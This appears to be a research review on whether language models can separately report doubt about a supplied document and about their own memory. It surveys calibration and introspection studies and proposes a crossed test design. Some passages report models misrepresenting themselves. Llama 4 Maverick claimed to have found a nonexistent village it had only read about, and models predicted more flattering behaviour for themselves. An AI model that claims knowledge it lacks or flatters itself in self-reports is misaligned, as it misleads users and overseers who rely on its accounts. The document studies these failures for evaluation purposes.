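Some models also claimed to know things they had only read in the document. When given a document that placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick claimed to have found a village of that name in Nebraska, but no such village exists.

To count such cases, Jeripity Venkata searched the responses that followed the document for phrases such as "I know" close to the document's answer, with no mention of the source. The search flagged 15.2% of Llama's responses and 3.6–6.2% of the other models'. About 40% of the flagged responses were false alarms, often because the model used such a phrase while assessing the claim. Correcting for this reduces Llama's rate to about 9%. Jeripity Venkata treats the uncorrected rates as upper limits, but the search could also have missed claims that were worded differently.

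### Why one rating is not enough

A more basic problem was that the meaning of the confidence question changed with the instructions. When a model had to answer only from the document, its rating meant confidence in the document, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges. When it had to use its own knowledge, the rating should have meant confidence in its memory. In the conflict condition, the rating could have meant confidence in the document, in the model's memory, or in the final answer after weighing both.

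Combining these ratings can hide a strong relationship. The correlation between GPT-4o's confidence and its choice to follow the document was −0.227 across all conditions, but −0.726 on obscure questions alone with the document-only condition excluded. For Claude without the reasoning stage, the correlations were −0.022 and −0.587. The smaller set also leaves out the famous questions, where most ratings were near the top of the scale, so the change in meaning may not account for the whole difference.

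The document-only condition is the more likely cause of Claude's result, because the models followed the document there 95–99% of the time, whatever their confidence. Jeripity Venkata offers another explanation, that Claude often followed the document with high confidence when told to use its own knowledge. But those responses are already included in the −0.587 for obscure questions.

The 0.134 figure also appears to combine all the conditions, so it may underestimate how well answers to a clearer question about memory would track the model's knowledge.

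In the earlier case, a memory held with 0.8 confidence conflicts with a source that is right 80% of the time. The model could be almost certain what the source states, think the source 80% reliable in general, and still give the source's claim only an even chance of being true. All three figures are reasonable, and a model asked for its "confidence" could report any of them. The same rating can also accompany opposite answers. Claude gave a confidence of 4 both when it accepted that Seki was a politician and when it rejected the claim.

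The format of the rating can cause further errors. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3 4B short puzzles about objects hidden in boxes, some of which lacked the information needed for a definite answer. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these when it completed a sentence with words such as "is" or "might be", and in 27% when it could reply "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave 80% of them a 5. These results come from one small model with its reasoning turned off, but they suggest that adding a second numerical rating would not guarantee two useful reports.

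### Asking for two judgments

The closest existing experiment asks a model to judge its own answer and the document separately. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, paired each question with one correct and one false document. They compared several ways of choosing between the document's answer and the model's closed-book answer:

- The model judges whether the document is correct. If so, the system uses the document's answer, and otherwise the closed-book answer.
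- The model judges whether its closed-book answer is correct. If so, the system uses it, and otherwise the document's answer.
- The model writes an assessment of its own answer, then of the document, and chooses between them.

The table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy on TriviaQA with each type of document. The last column is its average accuracy over six datasets, weighting true and false documents equally.

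| Method | True document | False document | Average, six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document simply added to the prompt | 96.0% | 12.3% | 51.7% |
| Judge the document | 92.3% | 47.4% | 63.5% |
| Judge its own answer | 88.7% | 71.7% | 65.0% |
| Assess both and choose | 92.3% | 71.3% | 69.5% |

Of the two judgments, the model's judgment of its own answer protected it better from false documents but lowered its accuracy more when the document was true. Making both judgments kept most of the benefit of each. Llama 3 8B's average rose much less, from 51.0% to 53.5%.

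Huang and colleagues scored only the final answers, so these results don't show whether either judgment was accurate. A model that underestimated the reliability of both the document and its memory could still choose correctly between them. The two judgments also weren't independent, because the model assessed the document partly by comparing it with the facts behind its own answer.

The researchers also trained Llama to assess both sources. They produced good examples by telling the model which answer was correct and asking it to explain why, and bad examples by telling it that the wrong answer was correct. They then trained it to prefer the good explanations, which raised its average to 62.4%. Because the model wrote these explanations to support an answer it had already been given, training on them may teach it to reach better conclusions without teaching it to describe its own doubts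 accurately.

Four searches of arXiv, a repository of research papers, found no study in which a model rates its doubt about a document and its doubt about its own memory, and the two ratings are scored separately. The searches covered only arXiv, and none specifically targeted ways to train models to give two ratings, so such work may exist.

Some systems obtain separate figures without relying on the model's own reports. Shin and colleagues' ERA does this with trained output layers. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which the model first writes six sets of short notes of relevant facts from memory. A small trained network estimates the probability that each note is true, partly from how often the note recurs. The model then states what is in the supplied context and what is in its own memory, and another trained component gives each candidate answer a probability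 *P*.

The user supplies the other judgment as π, the share of contexts expected to be right. If the component was trained on material where that share was π₀, the system adjusts the odds of any answer taken from the context:

new odds = old odds × (odds of π / odds of π₀)

In the experiments, π₀ was 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3. If a user instead expects half the contexts to be right, this triples the odds of an answer from the context, so a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.75. The user can therefore change the level of source doubt without changing the estimate of the model's memory. But because π is the same for every document, it can't single out the misprinted history in a generally reliable library.

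Pham and Tran scored answers by subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right. When the context contained a false answer, their system raised a Qwen3.5 model's score from −63.9 to 17.9. Treating memory separately was important, since removing the notes lowered the overall score from 45.3 to 23.6. The experiments used facts from a database, and the probabilities did not carry over well to ordinary passages, where the system gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right only 18% of the time.

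## How can a model's report of its doubt be checked?

A model could easily give two ratings, one for its memory and one for the document. How far to trust these ratings depends on three questions, and a report can do well on one question and badly on another.

- **Is the report calibrated?** The memory rating should match how often the model's closed-book answers are right, and the source rating should match how often the source is right.
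- **Does it name the factor that moved the answer?** If a model rejects a document because the source has a poor record, it should report doubt about the source.
- **Does it rest on self-knowledge?** A model may rate its memory of a small town's bridge at 50% only because anyone can see that the bridge is obscure. That rating could be well calibrated without containing any information about what this particular model has learned.

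*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets similar conditions. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate, it must change if the state changes, and the model must not have inferred it by reading its own output.

### Crossing memory with source reliability

ConfuseBench and UA-Bench leave out false documents, so a test of both doubts has to vary the model's memory and the source's reliability independently:

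1. Ask each question 20 times without a document, and form two groups of questions. The model's memory is strong if it is right about 90% of the time and weak if it is right about half the time. Match the groups for how famous their subjects are.
2. Write a short passage that answers each question, and add one of two records for its source. For example, archivists checked 200 of the source's earlier statements and found 180 correct, or found 100 correct. Change nothing else in the passage.
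3. Use every question with both records. Include passages that agree with the model's usual closed-book answer and passages that contradict it, in equal numbers.
4. Let the model answer, then copy the conversation. In one copy, ask how likely its own answer is to be right, leaving the document aside. In the other, ask how likely a statement from this source is to be right, leaving the model's own knowledge aside.
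5. Calculate how far each rating follows its own factor and how far it follows the other one.

Separate copies prevent the first rating from influencing the second. The phrases "leaving the document aside" and "leaving the model's own knowledge aside" matter because, under Merdes and colleagues' rule, a contradiction should lower trust in both the source and the remembered answer. A long, fixed record also limits this effect.

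The design pairs the same passages with both records, so the records can't both match how often the passages are right. Checking whether the source rating is calibrated therefore requires a separate set of passages that contain errors at the stated rates.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested doubt about sources and doubt about memory in separate prompts, without crossing the two. They credited the same false claim to Encyclopedia Britannica or to an anonymous Reddit post. Another prompt made no false claim but told the model that its memory for facts was unreliable. They measured how often they could decode each candidate answer from the model's activations, and subtracted the rate for the false answer from the rate for the remembered one. Crediting the claim to Britannica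 instead of Reddit lowered the difference from −0.22 to −0.40 in Gemma 3 27B and from 0.27 to 0.20 in Llama 3 70B. The warning about memory lowered it only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.42 in Gemma and from 0.61 to 0.56 in Llama. Because a warning doesn't weaken the memory itself, the crossed test uses questions for which the strength of the model's memory differs.

### A worked example

The ratings in this table are invented percentages, and a lower rating means more doubt. Each row covers the same number of questions.

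| Memory | Source | Model A, memory rating | Model A, source rating | Model B, memory rating | Model B, source rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (90% right) | Reliable (90% right) | 90 | 88 | 90 | 90 |
| Strong (90% right) | Unreliable (50% right) | 88 | 54 | 70 | 70 |
| Weak (50% right) | Reliable (90% right) | 54 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Weak (50% right) | Unreliable (50% right) | 52 | 52 | 50 | 50 |

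Model A separates doubt about sources from doubt about its own memory, while Model B lowers both ratings whenever the source is unreliable or its memory is weak. For a memory rating, the own effect is the average rating when memory is strong minus the average when memory is weak. The cross effect is the average rating when sources are reliable minus the average when they are unreliable. Model A's memory rating has an own effect of 89 − 53 = 36 and a cross effect of 72 − 70 = 2.

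| Rating | Own effect | Cross effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, memory | 36 | 2 | 34 |
| Model A, source | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Model B, memory | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Model B, source | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Perfect report | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Model B is nevertheless perfectly calibrated. It rates its memory 70 in two rows, where its closed-book answers are right 90% and 50% of the time, an average of 70%. Its source ratings also match accuracy on average. Model A is slightly less well calibrated, with errors of up to 4 points, but a user can tell only from Model A's ratings whether to check the document or look for another one.

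Model B would also pass a test that varied only memory strength, because its memory rating is higher when memory is strong. Only the crossed design shows that the rating responds just as much to the source.

The score must include both effects. A model that always gives 95 has a cross effect of zero, like a perfect report, but its own effect is also zero. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports similar behavior in models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked simply for a percentage.

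### Changing the document before or after the answer

The crossed test changes the source's track record before the model answers, so the change can affect the answer. Suppose a local history dates a bridge to 1897, but the model remembers 1907. The model answers 1897 when the history has a good track record and 1907 when it has a poor one. Nothing else changed, so the track record made the difference. An accurate report should attribute the second answer to doubt about the history. If the model instead reports that it became surer of its memory, the report is wrong.

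The ratings can also be right about the source without explaining the answer. A model may rate the history at 90 with one record and 50 with the other, yet answer 1897 both times. Its ratings correctly reflect the records, but the reported doubt had no visible effect on the answer. The experimenter therefore needs to compare the answers as well as the ratings, and to repeat runs with nothing changed, for the same reason that Khan and Bhuyan needed a control without planted words.

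Some evidence connects a model's stated doubt to its behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence helped predict whether it would decline to answer, even after accounting for the question's difficulty and for confidence calculated from the model's output probabilities. But stated confidence predicted accuracy less well than calculated confidence did. So a report can apparently reflect something that affects the model's choices and still be a poor estimate of whether the model is right.

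Changing the document after the answer tests how the model produces its report. The change can't affect why the model already answered 1897, so if the experimenter asks how reliable the source seemed when the model answered, the rating should stay the same. If the rating shifts to fit the changed document, the model must have reread the context to produce it. If the rating stays the same, it may come from something the model stored earlier, as Afendulev and colleagues found for source reports. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites similar evidence that models compute confidence while answering, store it near the answer and retrieve it when asked.

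A stable rating can still be false, because a model can store a mistaken estimate and retrieve it faithfully.

### Can an outside observer do as well?

An experimenter can test for self-knowledge by giving a second model the same transcript, without the ratings, and asking it to estimate the first model's doubts. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with special access to its own state should outperform the second model. The second model should also get examples showing how often the first model is right, because otherwise it could do worse just because it is unfamiliar with the first model.

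This comparison matters more for memory doubt than for source doubt. The source's record is in the transcript, so an observer should be able to rate the source as well as the model can, and a match doesn't count against the model's report. But the transcript doesn't show whether a particular model has learned when a bridge opened.

#### Predicting its own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known positive result. The researchers fine-tuned models to predict simple properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second letter of the answer or whether a number would be even. The models had to reply without writing out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

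On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in capability alone can't explain both results. More training examples did not close the gap.

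Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further training on questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

Perhaps a model predicts its own answers better than another model does because it runs through the hypothetical question internally and reads off the result. That could be useful for memory doubt, since a model might test its memory by silently trying to answer. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that the advantage may come from differences in the two models' training data or built-in tendencies rather than from introspection. Training each model to predict the other reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, because a model may find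 any similar model easier to predict.

The advantage also disappeared on the task closest to predicting a document's influence, which was to predict whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict what would change their own or each other's answers. The outside model did as well as the model predicting itself, although the paper cites another study in a similar setting where models predicted themselves better.

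#### Predicting its own tendencies

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked for broader predictions. They measured twelve model versions on nine tests of behaviour, including how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The models then predicted their own rates in different situations. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

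| Information supplied | Model predicts itself | Comparison | Comparison's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | Same model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other situations | 0.19 | Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same record | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | Same model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |

The other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model's behavior better than its own answers did, with an average correlation of 0.35. Given only a description, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject.

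Models sometimes behave so similarly that a self-report adds little. Blandfort and Pawar found this on tests of general ability, but models differed greatly on two tests of agents following policies. On those two tests, predictions about the model itself scored 0.11 and 0.22, while the generic question scored −0.09 and 0.02. But other models' answers about themselves scored 0.24 and 0.21, so this is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

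Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. On tests where a high rate was harmful, models given only a description of the test predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's ratings of its own memory might be similarly biased. Researchers could check for this in the crossed test by also asking the model to rate a typical model's memory.

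These results concern habits measured over many conversations, and the model need not represent those habits in any single run. Doubt about one remembered fact is narrower and might be easier to detect.

#### Predicting whether it knows a fact

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested almost exactly this kind of doubt. They took questions from SQuAD, hid the Wikipedia passages, and asked 20 models whether they could answer without them. They compared how well a model's own judgement and the average judgement of all the models predicted whether that model answered correctly. For GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.731 using its own judgement, sampled 20 times, and 0.751 using the average. For Claude 3 Haiku, it was 0.622 and 0.750.

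When one model reported that it could answer a question and another reported that it couldn't, their reports were barely related to which model did better. The correlation was 0.037, and it disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared models of similar accuracy. Models seem to roughly agree on which questions are hard and to differ mainly in how readily they report that they can answer.

An average of 20 judgements is hard to beat, though, because individual errors partly cancel out. It could outperform a model that has some private information about its memory. A fairer test is whether the model's own rating improves the observer's prediction. Blandfort and Pawar ran such a test for behaviour. Predictions made with the exact questions added a little to what other models' behaviour already showed (a partial correlation of 0.12), while reports based on a description added nothing detectable.

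Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found a small signal in a model's activations that another model's activations lacked. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations as it processed the question or a different model's. Over all the factual questions, the other model's activations worked about as well for two of the three target models. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of these questions, so a probe could succeed by detecting what the other model knew. On the questions where only one model was right, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%. There was no advantage in mathematics. These probes show that a model's activations contain some information about its own memory, but not that the model can report it.

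Other results are mixed. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no consistent advantage when models predicted their own correctness, while *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own tendencies, though the ability doesn't transfer easily between models or tasks. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a method that estimates confidence from a model's past attempts. It beat the model's stated confidence by 0.05 in AUROC, even among questions that were equally hard for other models. Using another model's record did not give this advantage, so a model's own stored history may reveal its weaknesses without any introspection.

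#### An observer that sees only two names

The observer can also be the model itself. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models 30 labelled examples and had them predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly the remembered or the false answer dominated their own activations. The models did better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that these models had some access to their internal states.

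Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tried to predict the same labels from only the subject and the false answer, such as "France" and "Rome". Their probes used the names' initial representations, before the model had processed any context, so they had no information about a conflict. The table shows the probes' accuracy.

| Model | Label | Model's own prediction | Probe on two names |
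|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Remembered answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | False answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Remembered answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | False answer | 42% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the names indicate how common each subject is. The comparison shows that the models' success is not evidence of introspection, because the task was possible without it. The models may not have used the same shortcut as the probes, which could learn from more examples than the models had in their prompts.

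### Changing the internal state directly

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models could report changes to their own activations that an observer couldn't see in the transcript. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a request to talk about a particular word, subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations in a new conversation. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one.

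A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then identified it correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it more agreeable.

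Singh and colleagues argue that the model may detect that something is unusual without detecting that its activations were changed. They repeated the experiment with open models and added prompts telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injection after these prompts, although there had been none. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention.

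*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) also found that large open models could notice an injection without reliably identifying the concept, and that they tended to name common, concrete things instead. A model with a similar limit on its reports of doubt would resemble Model B, which can detect that something is wrong but not whether the problem is the source or its memory.

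*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* is more positive. It reports no false alarms across varied prompts and traces detection to a computation spread over many parts of the network rather than to one simple direction. Removing the directions associated with refusal improved detection by about 50%, so models may be able to detect more than they normally report. The paper still describes the mechanism as anomaly detection, which is compatible with Singh and colleagues' objection.

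The method could extend the crossed test. After the model reads the history, an experimenter could steer its activations along the authority direction that Shih and colleagues identified, without changing the text. The source rating should then fall or rise while the memory rating stays the same. One control, based on Singh and colleagues' objection, would describe the source in the prompt as more or less authoritative. Another would inject an irrelevant concept to check whether the model reports every disturbance as doubt about the source.

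### Words on the tip of the tongue

A person with a word on the tip of the tongue can't produce it but expects to recognise it. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (*Knowing Without Naming*, 2026) tested whether language models have a similar state and can report it. They gave six models definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words. When a model failed to produce a word in 21 attempts, they tested whether it could pick the word out of four options.

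One definition described the belief that countries should manage their international relations without consulting others. Qwen2.5 72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times, but consistently chose the correct word, "unilateralism", from the list. When given the first letter, it produced the correct word in all 20 samples.

When the model failed to produce an English word and the recognition result was clear, it recognised the word 11.2 times as often as it didn't. Given the correct first letter, it produced the word 61.6% of the time, compared with 11.2% when it tried again without the letter. The model may be retrieving the word or searching for one that fits both the letter and the original clue, but either way, failing to produce a word doesn't mean that the model never learned it.

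To find out whether models could report the difference, Xia and colleagues let them reply that a word was on the tip of the tongue or that they didn't know it. Simple accuracy would be misleading. With recognised words so common, a model that always reported "tip of the tongue" would be right about 92% of the time. The researchers therefore used an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of a tip-of-the-tongue report for recognised words / odds of the same report for unrecognised words

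Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes this report for 90 of 100 recognised words and 9 of 10 unrecognised ones. The odds are 9 to 1 in both groups, so the ratio is 1 and the reports carry no information about which words the model recognises. A model that makes the report for only 10% of each group also gets a ratio of 1. The ratio has to work at both rates because models differ greatly in how often they make the report. In a wider comparison of 14 models on the English words, the number of reports ranged from 4 for Gemma 3 27B to 1,468 for Mistral 7B.

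When the researchers asked immediately after rejecting the model's wrong answer, the ratio was 1.06, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.50. The reports did not detectably separate the two kinds of failure, though the interval is wide enough to allow a modest separation. A question about memory doubt should follow the answer in the same conversation, because in a new one the model might come up with a different word and report its doubt about that instead.

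Measurements of the model, such as the entropy of its sampled answers, did somewhat better at distinguishing failed from successful attempts, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.84, while its stated confidence that it would recognise the word was at chance. But the other five models' average failure rate on the same word predicted failure better than any probe of the model's activations. An internal measurement that predicts errors may therefore mostly reflect how hard the question is for models in general.

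The result also complicates the crossed test's first step, because a document that names the right answer may help a model recognise something it couldn't produce alone. The model's memory could therefore be stronger than its closed-book score suggests. This may matter less for dates and places, since the same kind of hint recovered only 2% of answers when Xia and colleagues tested it on 300 facts that weren't about vocabulary.

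### What can fool the test

Several shortcuts could give a model a good score without reports that separate the two doubts or rest on self-knowledge:

- **Fame of the subject.** In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, the confidence of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama followed the fame of the subject more closely than whether they knew the fact, while Claude's followed both about equally. Matching questions for fame helps. A stricter check gives one question to two models, only one of which knows the answer. The text is then identical, so the model that knows should give its memory the higher rating.
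- **Cues in the prompt.** A model could learn to lower its source rating whenever it reads "100 of 200" without assessing the source. Some trials should instead show the source's past statements next to the correct answers and let the model work out the record. Names can be cues too, as Singh and colleagues' probes demonstrate.
- **Agreement between document and memory.** If reliable sources usually repeat what the model remembers, it can rate both highly because they match. The ratings for agreeing and contradicting passages therefore need separate scores.
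- **Training on the test itself.** A model can learn the expected pattern of ratings from examples. Testing it on new subjects and new ways of describing a source would expose narrow learning. An observer with the same training would show whether the improvement depends on self-knowledge.

Training can also change the knowledge or behaviour that the model is supposed to report. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models partly described how they had behaved before the training. After any such training, an experimenter would have to measure closed-book knowledge again before scoring the reports.
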